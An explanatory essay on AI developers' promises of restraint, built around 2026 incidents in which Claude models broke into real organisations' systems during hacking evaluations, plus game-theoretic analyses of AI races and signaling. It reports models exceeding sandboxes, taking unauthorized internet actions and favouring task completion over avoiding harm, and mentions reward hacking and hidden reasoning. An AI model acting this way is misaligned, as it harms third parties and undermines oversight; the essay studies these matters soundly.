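# Promises not to repeat a dangerous act, and reliance on AI developers' self-restraint

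## What does a promise not to repeat a dangerous act commit anyone to?

A promise of restraint is a public or private commitment not to do a stated dangerous thing, or not to do it again. States have asked one another for such promises since at least the nineteenth century, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now make them too, often after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 one such company, Anthropic, found that its Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The tests should have run in sealed simulations, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had stopped all such tests on July 23, the day the first signs turned up. It said it would monitor test records more closely,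 improve its tools for investigating them and check its vendors more strictly. It had resumed the tests by August 31.

Anthropic bound itself to less than a customer, a regulator or one of the three organizations might think from a quick reading of its promise. Understanding why takes some background on how AI companies work.

### How developers train and test models

Anthropic was one of several frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, in trouble that summer. In *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office listed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Meta case also began with an outside testing company's misconfiguration.

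Developers train a model rather than programming its behavior line by line. In training, a computer adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model until its output improves by some measure. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in practice settings called environments, a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A model can also earn a high score by fooling the scoring program, which developers call reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers search it for signs of trouble.

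A model's behavior comes out of training, so a developer can learn what a new model can do only by testing it. Developers do this before release to decide which safeguards the public version needs. A common test for hacking is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester hides secret information on a machine in a fictional network and instructs the model to break in and fetch it. The model works inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from everything else. To measure the model's full ability, testers also switch off the filters that block hacking in the public version, which leaves safety heavily dependent on the sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been relying largely on this single layer of defense.

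Some developers also set rules for themselves in advance through a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and its threshold for the most dangerous hacking ability is labeled Critical. On August 7, 2026, the company concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to this and to an earlier security incident. The company required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, and a significant number of research jobs stayed paused until they could meet that standard. It had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, pending more evidence that the models behave as intended.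 These are acts of self-restraint, meaning that the developer holds back by its own decision and no outside party can compel it to.

### The parts of a promise

Anyone who wants to rely on a promise of restraint needs to know who is promising, which act the promise rules out, for how long and with what exceptions. It is easy to forget that they also need to know who decides whether the promise has been broken and what happens if it has. If the promise does not specify one of these, the promiser can decide it later, once a dispute has begun.

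A promise by Anthropic alone would not bind Irregular, the outside testing company that supplied the faulty environments in Anthropic's case. Anthropic has therefore asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a common set of practices.

The length of France's promise decided part of the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France, which followed the sinking of a Greenpeace ship by French agents. France had undertaken to keep two of the agents on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but they left early. New Zealand wanted them sent back for the rest of the term. The tribunal refused, according to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition*, because the three years had by then run out and no duty remained to enforce. OpenAI's hold on its largest training run has no fixed term and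 ends whenever OpenAI finds the evidence good enough.

Anthropic has so far been the main judge of its own conduct. In July it classed the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, after a longer analysis, it withdrew that account and concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that favored carrying on, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to. It has since signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, for an investigation with wide access to records and staff. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and either side can decline to extend it, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR needs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules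 post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI will itself revise the Preparedness Framework, the rules it has to follow.

Neither company's announcements set a penalty for a further incident. The nearest thing is an internal procedure at OpenAI. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

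### One promise in two wordings

The act and the exceptions do most of the work in any promise, and small changes of wording can alter them a great deal. Suppose a developer wants to reassure the public after an incident like Anthropic's. Here is an invented promise that it might make:

> *Until December 31, 2027, neither we nor our contractors will run a hacking test on an unreleased model while the test environment has any internet connection, other than its link to the model itself.*

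And here is a looser version, also invented:

> *We will not run unsafe tests on our models, except where realistic testing requires internet access and appropriate safeguards are in place.*

If a contractor leaves a connection open by mistake and the model never uses it, the developer has still broken the strict promise as soon as the test starts. Under the loose wording, the developer can reply that it believed the environment was sealed and that a test in which nothing happened was not unsafe. If the developer instead connects a test to the internet on purpose, with a monitor in place, and the model attacks a stranger's server, the developer broke the strict promise when it made the connection. It may well have kept the loose promise, because the exception covers the decision to connect. The question is then whether the monitor was an appropriate safeguard, which the attack alone does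 not settle.

The strict promise doesn't cover every dangerous act of this kind. If the developer connects a model to the internet to test its bookkeeping, and the model breaks into a bank, the developer has not broken the strict promise, because this was not a hacking test. Under the loose promise, critics could at least argue that the developer had broken its word.

Anthropic's own practices for testers fall between the two. By default, a hacking test runs without internet access, and someone verifies this before each evaluation. But some tests may need the internet, and for those Anthropic and the outside tester will determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes out of bounds. There are legitimate reasons for this exception, since a test without the internet may be less realistic, but it also leaves a real gap. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government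 body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access.

Developers now favor the word "pacing" for holding back, which is vaguer than either invented promise. Axios called the word anodyne in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A developer that has promised only to pace itself can slow down by almost any amount and claim to have kept its promise.

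### Stopping, not repeating, and preventing

Announcements after an accident tend to conflate three undertakings: to stop the act, not to repeat it, and to take measures that make a repeat less likely. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, separates them in Article 30. A state that has broken an international obligation must cease the act if it is continuing and, if circumstances require, offer "appropriate assurances and guarantees of non-repetition." These articles concern states and do not bind companies, but the distinction is still useful.

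The Commission's commentary also distinguishes assurances from guarantees. An assurance is normally a verbal declaration that the state will respect the obligation in future. A guarantee involves something more, such as preventive measures. Injured states have not always specified which they wanted. After Russian warships fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in 1904, Britain demanded security against a recurrence but left its form open. In the Trail Smelter case, over fumes that drifted from Canada into the United States, the arbitrators specified the measures that the smelter had to adopt. In the LaGrand case, the International Court of Justice accepted a commitment to specific measures as a sufficient general assurance.

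Each kind of promise is broken in a different way. A developer breaks a promise to stop an act by continuing it. It breaks a promise not to repeat the act if the act happens again, whatever precautions it took. Similarly, under Article 14, a state that must prevent an event is in breach once the event occurs. A developer breaks a promise to take preventive measures only by failing to take them, whether or not an accident follows.

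Sorted this way, Anthropic's response consists of a stop on July 23 followed by measures, including a program that detects and blocks escape attempts as they happen, stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes, and the practices for outside testers. Anthropic did not promise that no Claude model would ever again break into a stranger's system. OpenAI responded similarly after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. It deactivated an unreleased model that was involved and said it was strengthening protections for future training and tests (OpenAI, 2026). Another break-in by either company's models would be serious, but it might not break any promise.

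### Failures of will and failures of ability

A promiser can break its promise because it changes its mind. For example, a developer might suspend a training run, then restart it after a rival releases a stronger model. This is a failure of will, because the developer could have kept its promise and chose not to. A promiser can also break its promise because it is unable to prevent the act, however much it wants to.

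Anthropic has described a clear case of trying to follow its own rule and failing. It tries hard not to train its models on their own chain of thought, because it is concerned that this teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning. But it found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the chain of thought. Anthropic says this was an accident and that the rule had not changed.

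An honest developer also can't promise more about its models than it is able to deliver. Anthropic rebuilt the circumstances of one break-in as a simulation and tested several models in it. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the original incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time. For the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the figure was roughly 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about how far results from a simulation carry over to the real world. But given these results, a developer can promise to seal its sandbox much more confidently than it can promise that its models will behave well in an unsealed one. The International Court of Justice has similarly acknowledged that a state may not be in a position to give a firm guarantee of non-repetition.

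Unwillingness and inability are harder to tell apart when the inability results from earlier choices. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of them for repair. Missing a defective environment was a failure of ability, but the company had chosen the pace. Under Article 23 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state has an excuse if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to perform its obligation. The excuse is unavailable if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. By that standard, a developer that orders a model to attack things with its safeguards off could not easily use the sandbox's failure to contain the model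 as an excuse.

The two failures need different remedies. The threat of a penalty may make a developer more determined to keep its promise, but it will not by itself uncover a misconfiguration that nobody knows about. Better monitoring finds the misconfiguration but does not help once the developer's leaders have decided to go ahead anyway.

### Old breaches discovered late

In August 2026, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January, about six months before Anthropic stopped its tests in July. The break-in was therefore not a repetition after the halt, even though it was discovered later.

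Under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a breach by a completed act occurs when the state performs the act, even if the effects continue. Under Article 13, there is no breach unless the obligation binds the state at that time. Whether an act broke a promise therefore depends on the dates of the act and the promise, not on when the act was discovered or published. The January break-in may have violated some earlier undertaking, but it cannot have violated one that Anthropic made in July.

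Continuing a dangerous act is different from repeating it. Suppose a developer promises in July to seal every test environment, but doesn't notice until August that one connection has been open since January. The developer is in breach from the day its promise takes effect until someone closes the connection, because it has failed to stop the act, even though it hasn't repeated it.

Late discoveries affect how far to trust a developer because they show how well it can find its own past incidents. Anthropic's July review covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no further case of similar severity. The January break-in is a reason to doubt that the July review was complete, but it is not evidence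 that the company went back on anything it said that month.

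## Why might a developer that means its promise later break it?

A developer can sincerely promise to stop at some danger point and then no longer want to stop when it gets there. Theorists call this a commitment problem. Keeping the promise will go against the developer's interest later on, and other people can often foresee this.

### Good plans that stop being good

The economist Thomas Schelling gave an early account of this problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagines a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go, and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Both would be better off if the kidnapper could believe the promise. But he knows that once the prisoner is free, the prisoner will have every reason to go to the police, so he doesn't release him. Schelling concludes that a promiser benefits when others can punish it. The "right" to be sued, which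 textbooks list among a corporation's legal privileges, is valuable because few people would lend money to a company they could not sue.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the problem arises even for a well-meaning government with no rival. Suppose the government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know the government will want to protect the houses once they are built, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it freely, but if the government always did this, inventors would have little reason to invent.

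Kydland and Prescott's general argument has two periods. In the first, people act on what they expect the government to do in the second. In the second, the government picks whatever is best given what people have already done. Its choice can no longer affect their earlier behavior, so it ignores that effect, which someone drawing up the best plan in advance would have included. The government's choice matches the advance plan only if people's earlier behavior did not depend on the later policy, or if that behavior did not affect the outcome. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one available at the start but no longer the best when it is time to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott stress that shortsightedness is not the cause, since the government in their argument takes the whole future into account at every step.

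### At the threshold, with a rival close behind

Suppose that in January a developer promises to stop training if one of its models becomes able to attack a power grid without human help. It expects this to be two years away, and its nearest rival is a year behind. The promise requires almost no sacrifice that day and immediately helps the developer. Worried researchers take jobs there, some customers prefer it, and legislators conclude that a law can wait. Eighteen months later, one of its models gains this ability, and the rival is now six weeks behind.

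By then the developer has already gained most of what the promise could bring it. The researchers are on the payroll and the legislators have moved on. Like the government once the invention exists, the developer sees mainly what it would lose by keeping its word. It now has more to lose, because stopping would give up the lead. Stopping would also do less good. If the rival will cross the same line in six weeks anyway, stopping may delay the danger by only six weeks. Somebody in the company will argue that it is better for a careful developer to get there first, and may well believe it.

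In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models these pressures. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out every developer's stake, but each counts only its own loss when choosing its speed, and going faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. In the main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would stretch this to 69 months. If just one developer slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. These results are not forecasts, since Gan took the 18 months from another group's scenario and tuned the strength of competition so that the developers would choose that speed.

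Anthropic has narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models. The promise now lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no developer could realistically slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this problem a prisoner's dilemma, after the best-known game in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices.

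### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Two hypothetical developers each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one developer's payoff in each case. The other's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
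| Developer races | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Suppose a developer and its rival each choose whether to race or hold back. If the rival holds back, the developer gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. A promise doesn't help by itself, because it doesn't change the payoffs. Schelling used this game in 1956 to illustrate why people need enforceable promises. He pointed out that even if the players move in turn, whoever goes second has an incentive to cheat.

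Developers' real preferences may not look like this. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). These answers suggest that both men prefer 3 to 1, but don't show whether either would prefer 5 to 3. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites some theorists who think racing is so dangerous that mutual restraint is the best outcome for everyone.

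### When the game repeats

Developers decide whether to race with each training run, so if one races today, its rival may race tomorrow in response. To see how much this threat of retaliation encourages restraint, suppose each developer holds back until it sees the other race, then races in every later round.

The result depends on a number called the discount factor, written δ (delta), which lies between 0 and 1. It measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff in this one. With δ = 0.9, a developer values 10 next round as much as 9 now. If both hold back forever, each gets

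R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A developer that cheats gets the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good as cheating when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

With these payoffs, a developer that cheats gains 2 in the current round and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.5, each later loss counts half as much as the one before, so together they add up to 2, the same as the gain. A developer that values the future more than this does better by keeping its word, even without a court or inspector to enforce it.

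Schelling had made the same point in words, arguing that many agreements are enforceable because cheating would destroy the prospect of future dealings. He advised dividing a large bargain into small pieces, so that nobody ever has to risk much on the other's good faith. Two developers might get further by each holding back for a month at a time than by promising a year at once.

The discount factor δ reflects both the developer's patience and the probability that there will be another round in which the rival can respond. AI may differ from most businesses in that probability, because many people in the field expect that AI will soon speed up AI research. A developer may therefore come to believe that a lead of a few months could settle the race for good, leaving no rival able to punish it for breaking its promise.

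Suppose a developer values next round's payoffs at 95 percent of this round's, but sees a 30 percent chance that the current round will be decisive. Its δ is then 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. If it thinks the chance is 50 percent, δ falls to about 0.48 and the promise fails, even though the developer is as patient as before. The same belief also makes cheating more tempting. With T at 9 instead of 5, the developer needs a δ of at least 0.75 to keep its promise. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a formal study of rivalry between states, likewise finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins.

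Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to race, racing is still the best choice for both, however patient they are.

### Cheating that the rival does not notice

A training run happens inside a company's data centers, and competitors may not learn of it for months. So far we have assumed that the rival sees every breach immediately. To allow for delay, let q be the probability that the rival detects cheating in any given round, and suppose that the rival keeps holding back until it detects cheating.

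Write V for the total value of cheating in every round. The cheater gets T now. In the next round, with probability q, the rival has found out and both race from then on. With probability 1 − q it has not, and the cheater is back where it started:

V = T + δ [ qP / (1 − δ) + (1 − q)V ].

Solving for V and requiring that it be no larger than R / (1 − δ) gives

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

The left side is what the cheater would lose from the next round on, weighted by the chance that its rival detects the cheating. The right side is what the cheater gains while undetected. With the payoffs in the table, both differences equal 2 and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 / (1 + q). When detection is certain, the threshold is 0.5, as before. It rises to 0.8 when q = 0.25, which means a cheater lasts four rounds on average, and to about 0.91 when q = 0.1. The developer in the earlier example, with a δ of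 0.67, would keep its promise if its rival could watch closely, but break it if the rival could check only occasionally.

These figures may even be too optimistic, because a cheater in this game loses all its advantage as soon as the rival reacts. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms whose capabilities grow over time, with a risk of disaster that depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Each firm can hide its new models for a while before releasing them. By the time the rival discovers the breach, the cheater has built a lead, which it keeps even if the rival then races at full speed. At moderate levels of risk, restraint therefore breaks down if firms can hide their models for longer than a certain time.

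In their model, the size of the danger also matters. If the risk is low, the firms race, and no threat of retaliation will hold them to a safe pace. If the risk is high enough, they can keep to that pace however long cheating takes to detect, because a would-be cheater fears the disaster itself. The risk must be high to have this effect, since the firms count only their own lost profits. Quicker detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is irreversible, it can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

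In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of roughly this kind. Paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

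The experimenters had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The experimenters looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Unsafe players also endangered only themselves, whereas an AI developer may endanger everyone.

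### "Racing to the Precipice"

The repeated game treats restraint as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how much safety each competitor would give up in a single race to build the first powerful AI.

Their model has n teams. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

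Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Take the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds to the risk of disaster in the one case in n that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

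s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams were half as hostile, they would choose complete safety. Risk also falls as μ grows, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners gains a team less.

Surprisingly, disaster can be more likely when the teams all know one another's capabilities. In the example above, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent with two teams and from 80 to 83 percent with five. The most capable team then always wins, and it needs only a large enough margin that the runner-up would not gain by cutting corners to overtake it. The closer the runner-up, the more safety the leader must give up to keep that margin. The developer at the threshold with a rival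 six weeks behind is in this position.

If each team knows only its own capability, more competitors can make the race safer, provided that skill matters enough. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

This differs from the repeated game, in which seeing more of a rival makes restraint easier, because the two models involve different kinds of knowledge. In the repeated game, a developer learns whether its rival is keeping its promise and can respond. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams learn how strong their rivals are, and the race is over before anyone can respond. Even knowledge of strength can sometimes make restraint easier, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, since rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less.

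Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a good deal. Teams have either perfect knowledge or none, are all equally hostile to one another, and jump straight to the equilibrium. They cannot make or break promises. Nobody outside the race can reward or punish a team, and precautions only reduce a team's chances of winning.

### Rewards for holding back

Real developers do have outsiders to please. Customers may avoid a company they think reckless, and researchers may refuse to work there. An insurer could charge more to cover a developer that drops its safeguards, and a regulator could fine it or delay it.

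Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy relies on forces like these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company that develops AI responsibly can lead its competitors to do the same, because they can adopt the safety techniques it publishes and have to match its practices to keep attracting good people. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a very real race to the bottom, but considers the Race to the Top a powerful way to counteract it.

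In terms of the table, Amodei disputes that the payoffs come only from the race. If outsiders gave a developer an extra 2 or more per round for holding back, and withdrew it as soon as the developer raced, holding back would never be the worse choice and the dilemma would disappear. But again, outsiders can't see everything. Suppose the bonus is worth 1 per round and goes to any developer that people believe is holding back, including an uncaught cheater. With q = 0.25, the required δ falls only from 0.8 to about 0.73. Amodei also rejects the assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* that precautions can only slow a team down, because a reputation for responsibility helps a company hire the people who make it more capable.

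Some evidence suggests that the public rewards restraint. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude. Axios reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. But OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the department's response, so the government still had a supplier. Refusing a particular use of a model also differs from halting the training of a new one.

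Regulators have so far added less restraint than one might expect. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because each developer still gains as much as before from going faster.

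Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, replied that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that other companies copy this as well as its good practices. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that his strategy works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead accelerates the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies this acceleration. Mowshowitz disagrees, because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate and thinks a company can set an example from second place. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice mainly because they want the job, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters.

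Mowshowitz objects to both models' assumption that developers' actions don't change the conditions of the race. In *Racing to the Precipice* each team's capability is independent of the others', and in the repeated game the payoffs and δ stay the same whatever the developers do. If a leader's progress spurs its rivals on, it can hasten the point at which one lead might be decisive, and so lower δ for everyone. He would also question the 3 in the table, which rests on the assumption that what developers do when they hold back is reasonably safe.

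Amodei's case is strongest for practices that a company can adopt without slowing down. For example, OpenAI followed Anthropic in committing to admit outside evaluators, and neither had to fall behind to do so. Stopping at a threshold would set a company back far more, and recruits and customers would have to care a great deal about safety to make up for it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why the company would realize this in time, or why it would then stop.

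## How do negotiators judge whether a promise of restraint is credible?

A negotiator can't directly observe whether a developer means its promise of restraint. The developer has reason to say it will stop at the danger point whether or not it plans to. The negotiator has to judge from other things, such as what the developer gives up by making the promise, how it has behaved before and what it will want when the time comes to stop. Most research on these judgments concerns states, and much of it concerns threats, so the findings don't always apply well to companies and promises.

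### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it is no harder or riskier for the speaker when it is false than when it is true. A chief executive who says the company would never train a dangerous model is engaging in cheap talk, and so is a diplomat who gives the same assurance in private. Cheap talk can be useful when both sides want the same outcome, because neither has a reason to lie, but it is of little use when the speaker would gain by deceiving the listener.

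A costly signal is an act that is less of a burden for a party that intends to keep its promise than for a party that does not. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a government to send one. It can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as moving troops to a border. It can also tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. For example, a leader who breaks a public pledge may face angry voters, which Fearon calls an audience cost.

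Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of signal. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Signal | When the developer pays | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
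| Sunk cost | Now | No | It spends $200 million on a sealed test site |
| Installment cost | Later | No | It signs a five-year contract for outside inspections that it cannot cancel |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | It agrees to pay customers $1 billion if it trains a model above a stated size |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | It deposits $1 billion with a bank, which returns the money in stages while it keeps its promise |

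In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made the sender more believable only when the costs were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low.

Negotiators can learn much more from a cost that depends on whether a developer keeps its promise than from one that doesn't. Suppose a promise of restraint would persuade legislators to drop a strict bill. This is worth $600 million to a developer that will keep the promise and $1 billion to one that plans to break it, because the second can also train its dangerous model undisturbed. If the legislators ask for a sunk cost of $500 million, which is the same whether or not the promise is kept, both developers will pay it and the legislators will learn nothing about which is honest. If they ask for $800 million, only the dishonest developer will pay.

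Patell and Guest (2026) make a similar argument about states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think sunk costs are poorly suited to this, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from reassuring its rivals.

A $2 billion penalty for breaking the promise would distinguish the two developers much better, because the honest one expects never to pay it. But the penalty has to exceed what the developer could gain by breaking its word, and in AI that gain might be enormous. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A country that gained overwhelming power from AI might no longer care what other countries thought of it, and a developer that expected to win the AI race permanently might not care about losing customers.

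Somebody also has to collect the penalty. A deposit makes this easier because the developer has already handed over the money. Patell and Guest count such deposits among the more promising signals, but note that governments have little experience with them and that even a large deposit might be too small.

Outsiders can easily misjudge how much a developer gives up to send a real signal. Anthropic lost government business but also gained downloads because of its dispute with the Defense Department. OpenAI's hold on its largest training run could be very expensive, but a competitor can't tell how expensive without knowing whether the run was otherwise ready to start.

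### Working out what a signal is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a negotiator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer is restrained, meaning that it intends to keep its promise. The developer then takes some step, such as making a statement or paying a deposit. The rule is

P(restrained | step) = P(step | restrained) × P(restrained) / P(step),

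where P(step | restrained) is the probability that a restrained developer would take the step, and P(step) is the probability that a developer of either kind would.

If the step is a statement that every developer would make, both of these probabilities are 1 and the negotiator's estimate stays at 50 percent. Now suppose that 90 percent of restrained developers would take a certain costly step, but only 20 percent of the others would. The calculation becomes

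0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

If the developer takes the step, the negotiator should be about 82 percent confident that the developer is restrained. If the developer declines, that estimate should fall to about 11 percent, so asking for a burdensome step can be well worthwhile even if the developer is likely to refuse.

The estimate depends heavily on how many unrestrained developers would also take the step. If 70 percent of them would, because they expect to profit from being trusted, the estimate rises only to 56 percent. It also depends on the negotiator's initial estimate. A negotiator who began at 20 percent would reach just 53 percent after the original step.

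All these figures are invented, and a real negotiator would have to guess at them. They also describe only the developer's current intentions. Patell and Guest note that most theories of signaling assume a party's intentions stay fixed, but leaders change their minds or are replaced. They call this the type shift problem. If a restrained developer has a one in four chance of abandoning restraint before it reaches the danger point, the 82 percent falls to about 61 percent.

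### Building trust in small steps

Two parties may both want restraint and still be too suspicious of each other to try it. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma when two states each arm out of fear and so frighten each other. Some of these scholars, known as offensive realists, think signals of peaceful intent can't solve the problem. They argue that if holding back is risky, even a peaceful state won't dare to do it, and if it is safe, an aggressive state will do it too and attack later.

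The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that there is always an intermediate level of risk at which only the peaceful state will hold back. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a version of Kydd's model, which works as follows if the parties are AI developers.

Two developers play two rounds, and in each round both choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. In the second round, a restrained developer gets 2 if both hold back, 1 if it races alone, 0 if both race and −1 if it alone holds back. An unrestrained developer has the same payoffs, except that it gets 2 for racing alone and 1 if both hold back. In the first round, all payoffs are multiplied by a number α, so a small α means little is at stake in that round. Each developer knows whether it is restrained itself and thinks there is a probability t that the other is.

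The first round reveals which developers are restrained only if an unrestrained developer prefers to race immediately. If it pretends to be restrained, it loses α in the first round whatever the other developer does. In return, it has a probability t of being able to exploit a trusting rival in the second round, and exploiting one is worth 2. It will therefore race immediately if α is at least 2t.

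A restrained developer must also be willing to hold back. If the other developer is restrained too, holding back earns it α more than racing would, and if not, it loses α. On average this costs α(1 − 2t), and it brings the same chance of t to gain 2 in the second round, this time from mutual restraint. Putting the two conditions together, the signal works when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

If each developer thinks the chance that the other is restrained is one in three, α must lie between about 0.67 and 2. If they think the chance is one in ten, α must lie between 0.2 and 0.25. If they think it is one half or more, α has no upper limit. Because the range never disappears, Kydd thinks restrained parties can always find a way to identify each other, however suspicious they are at first.

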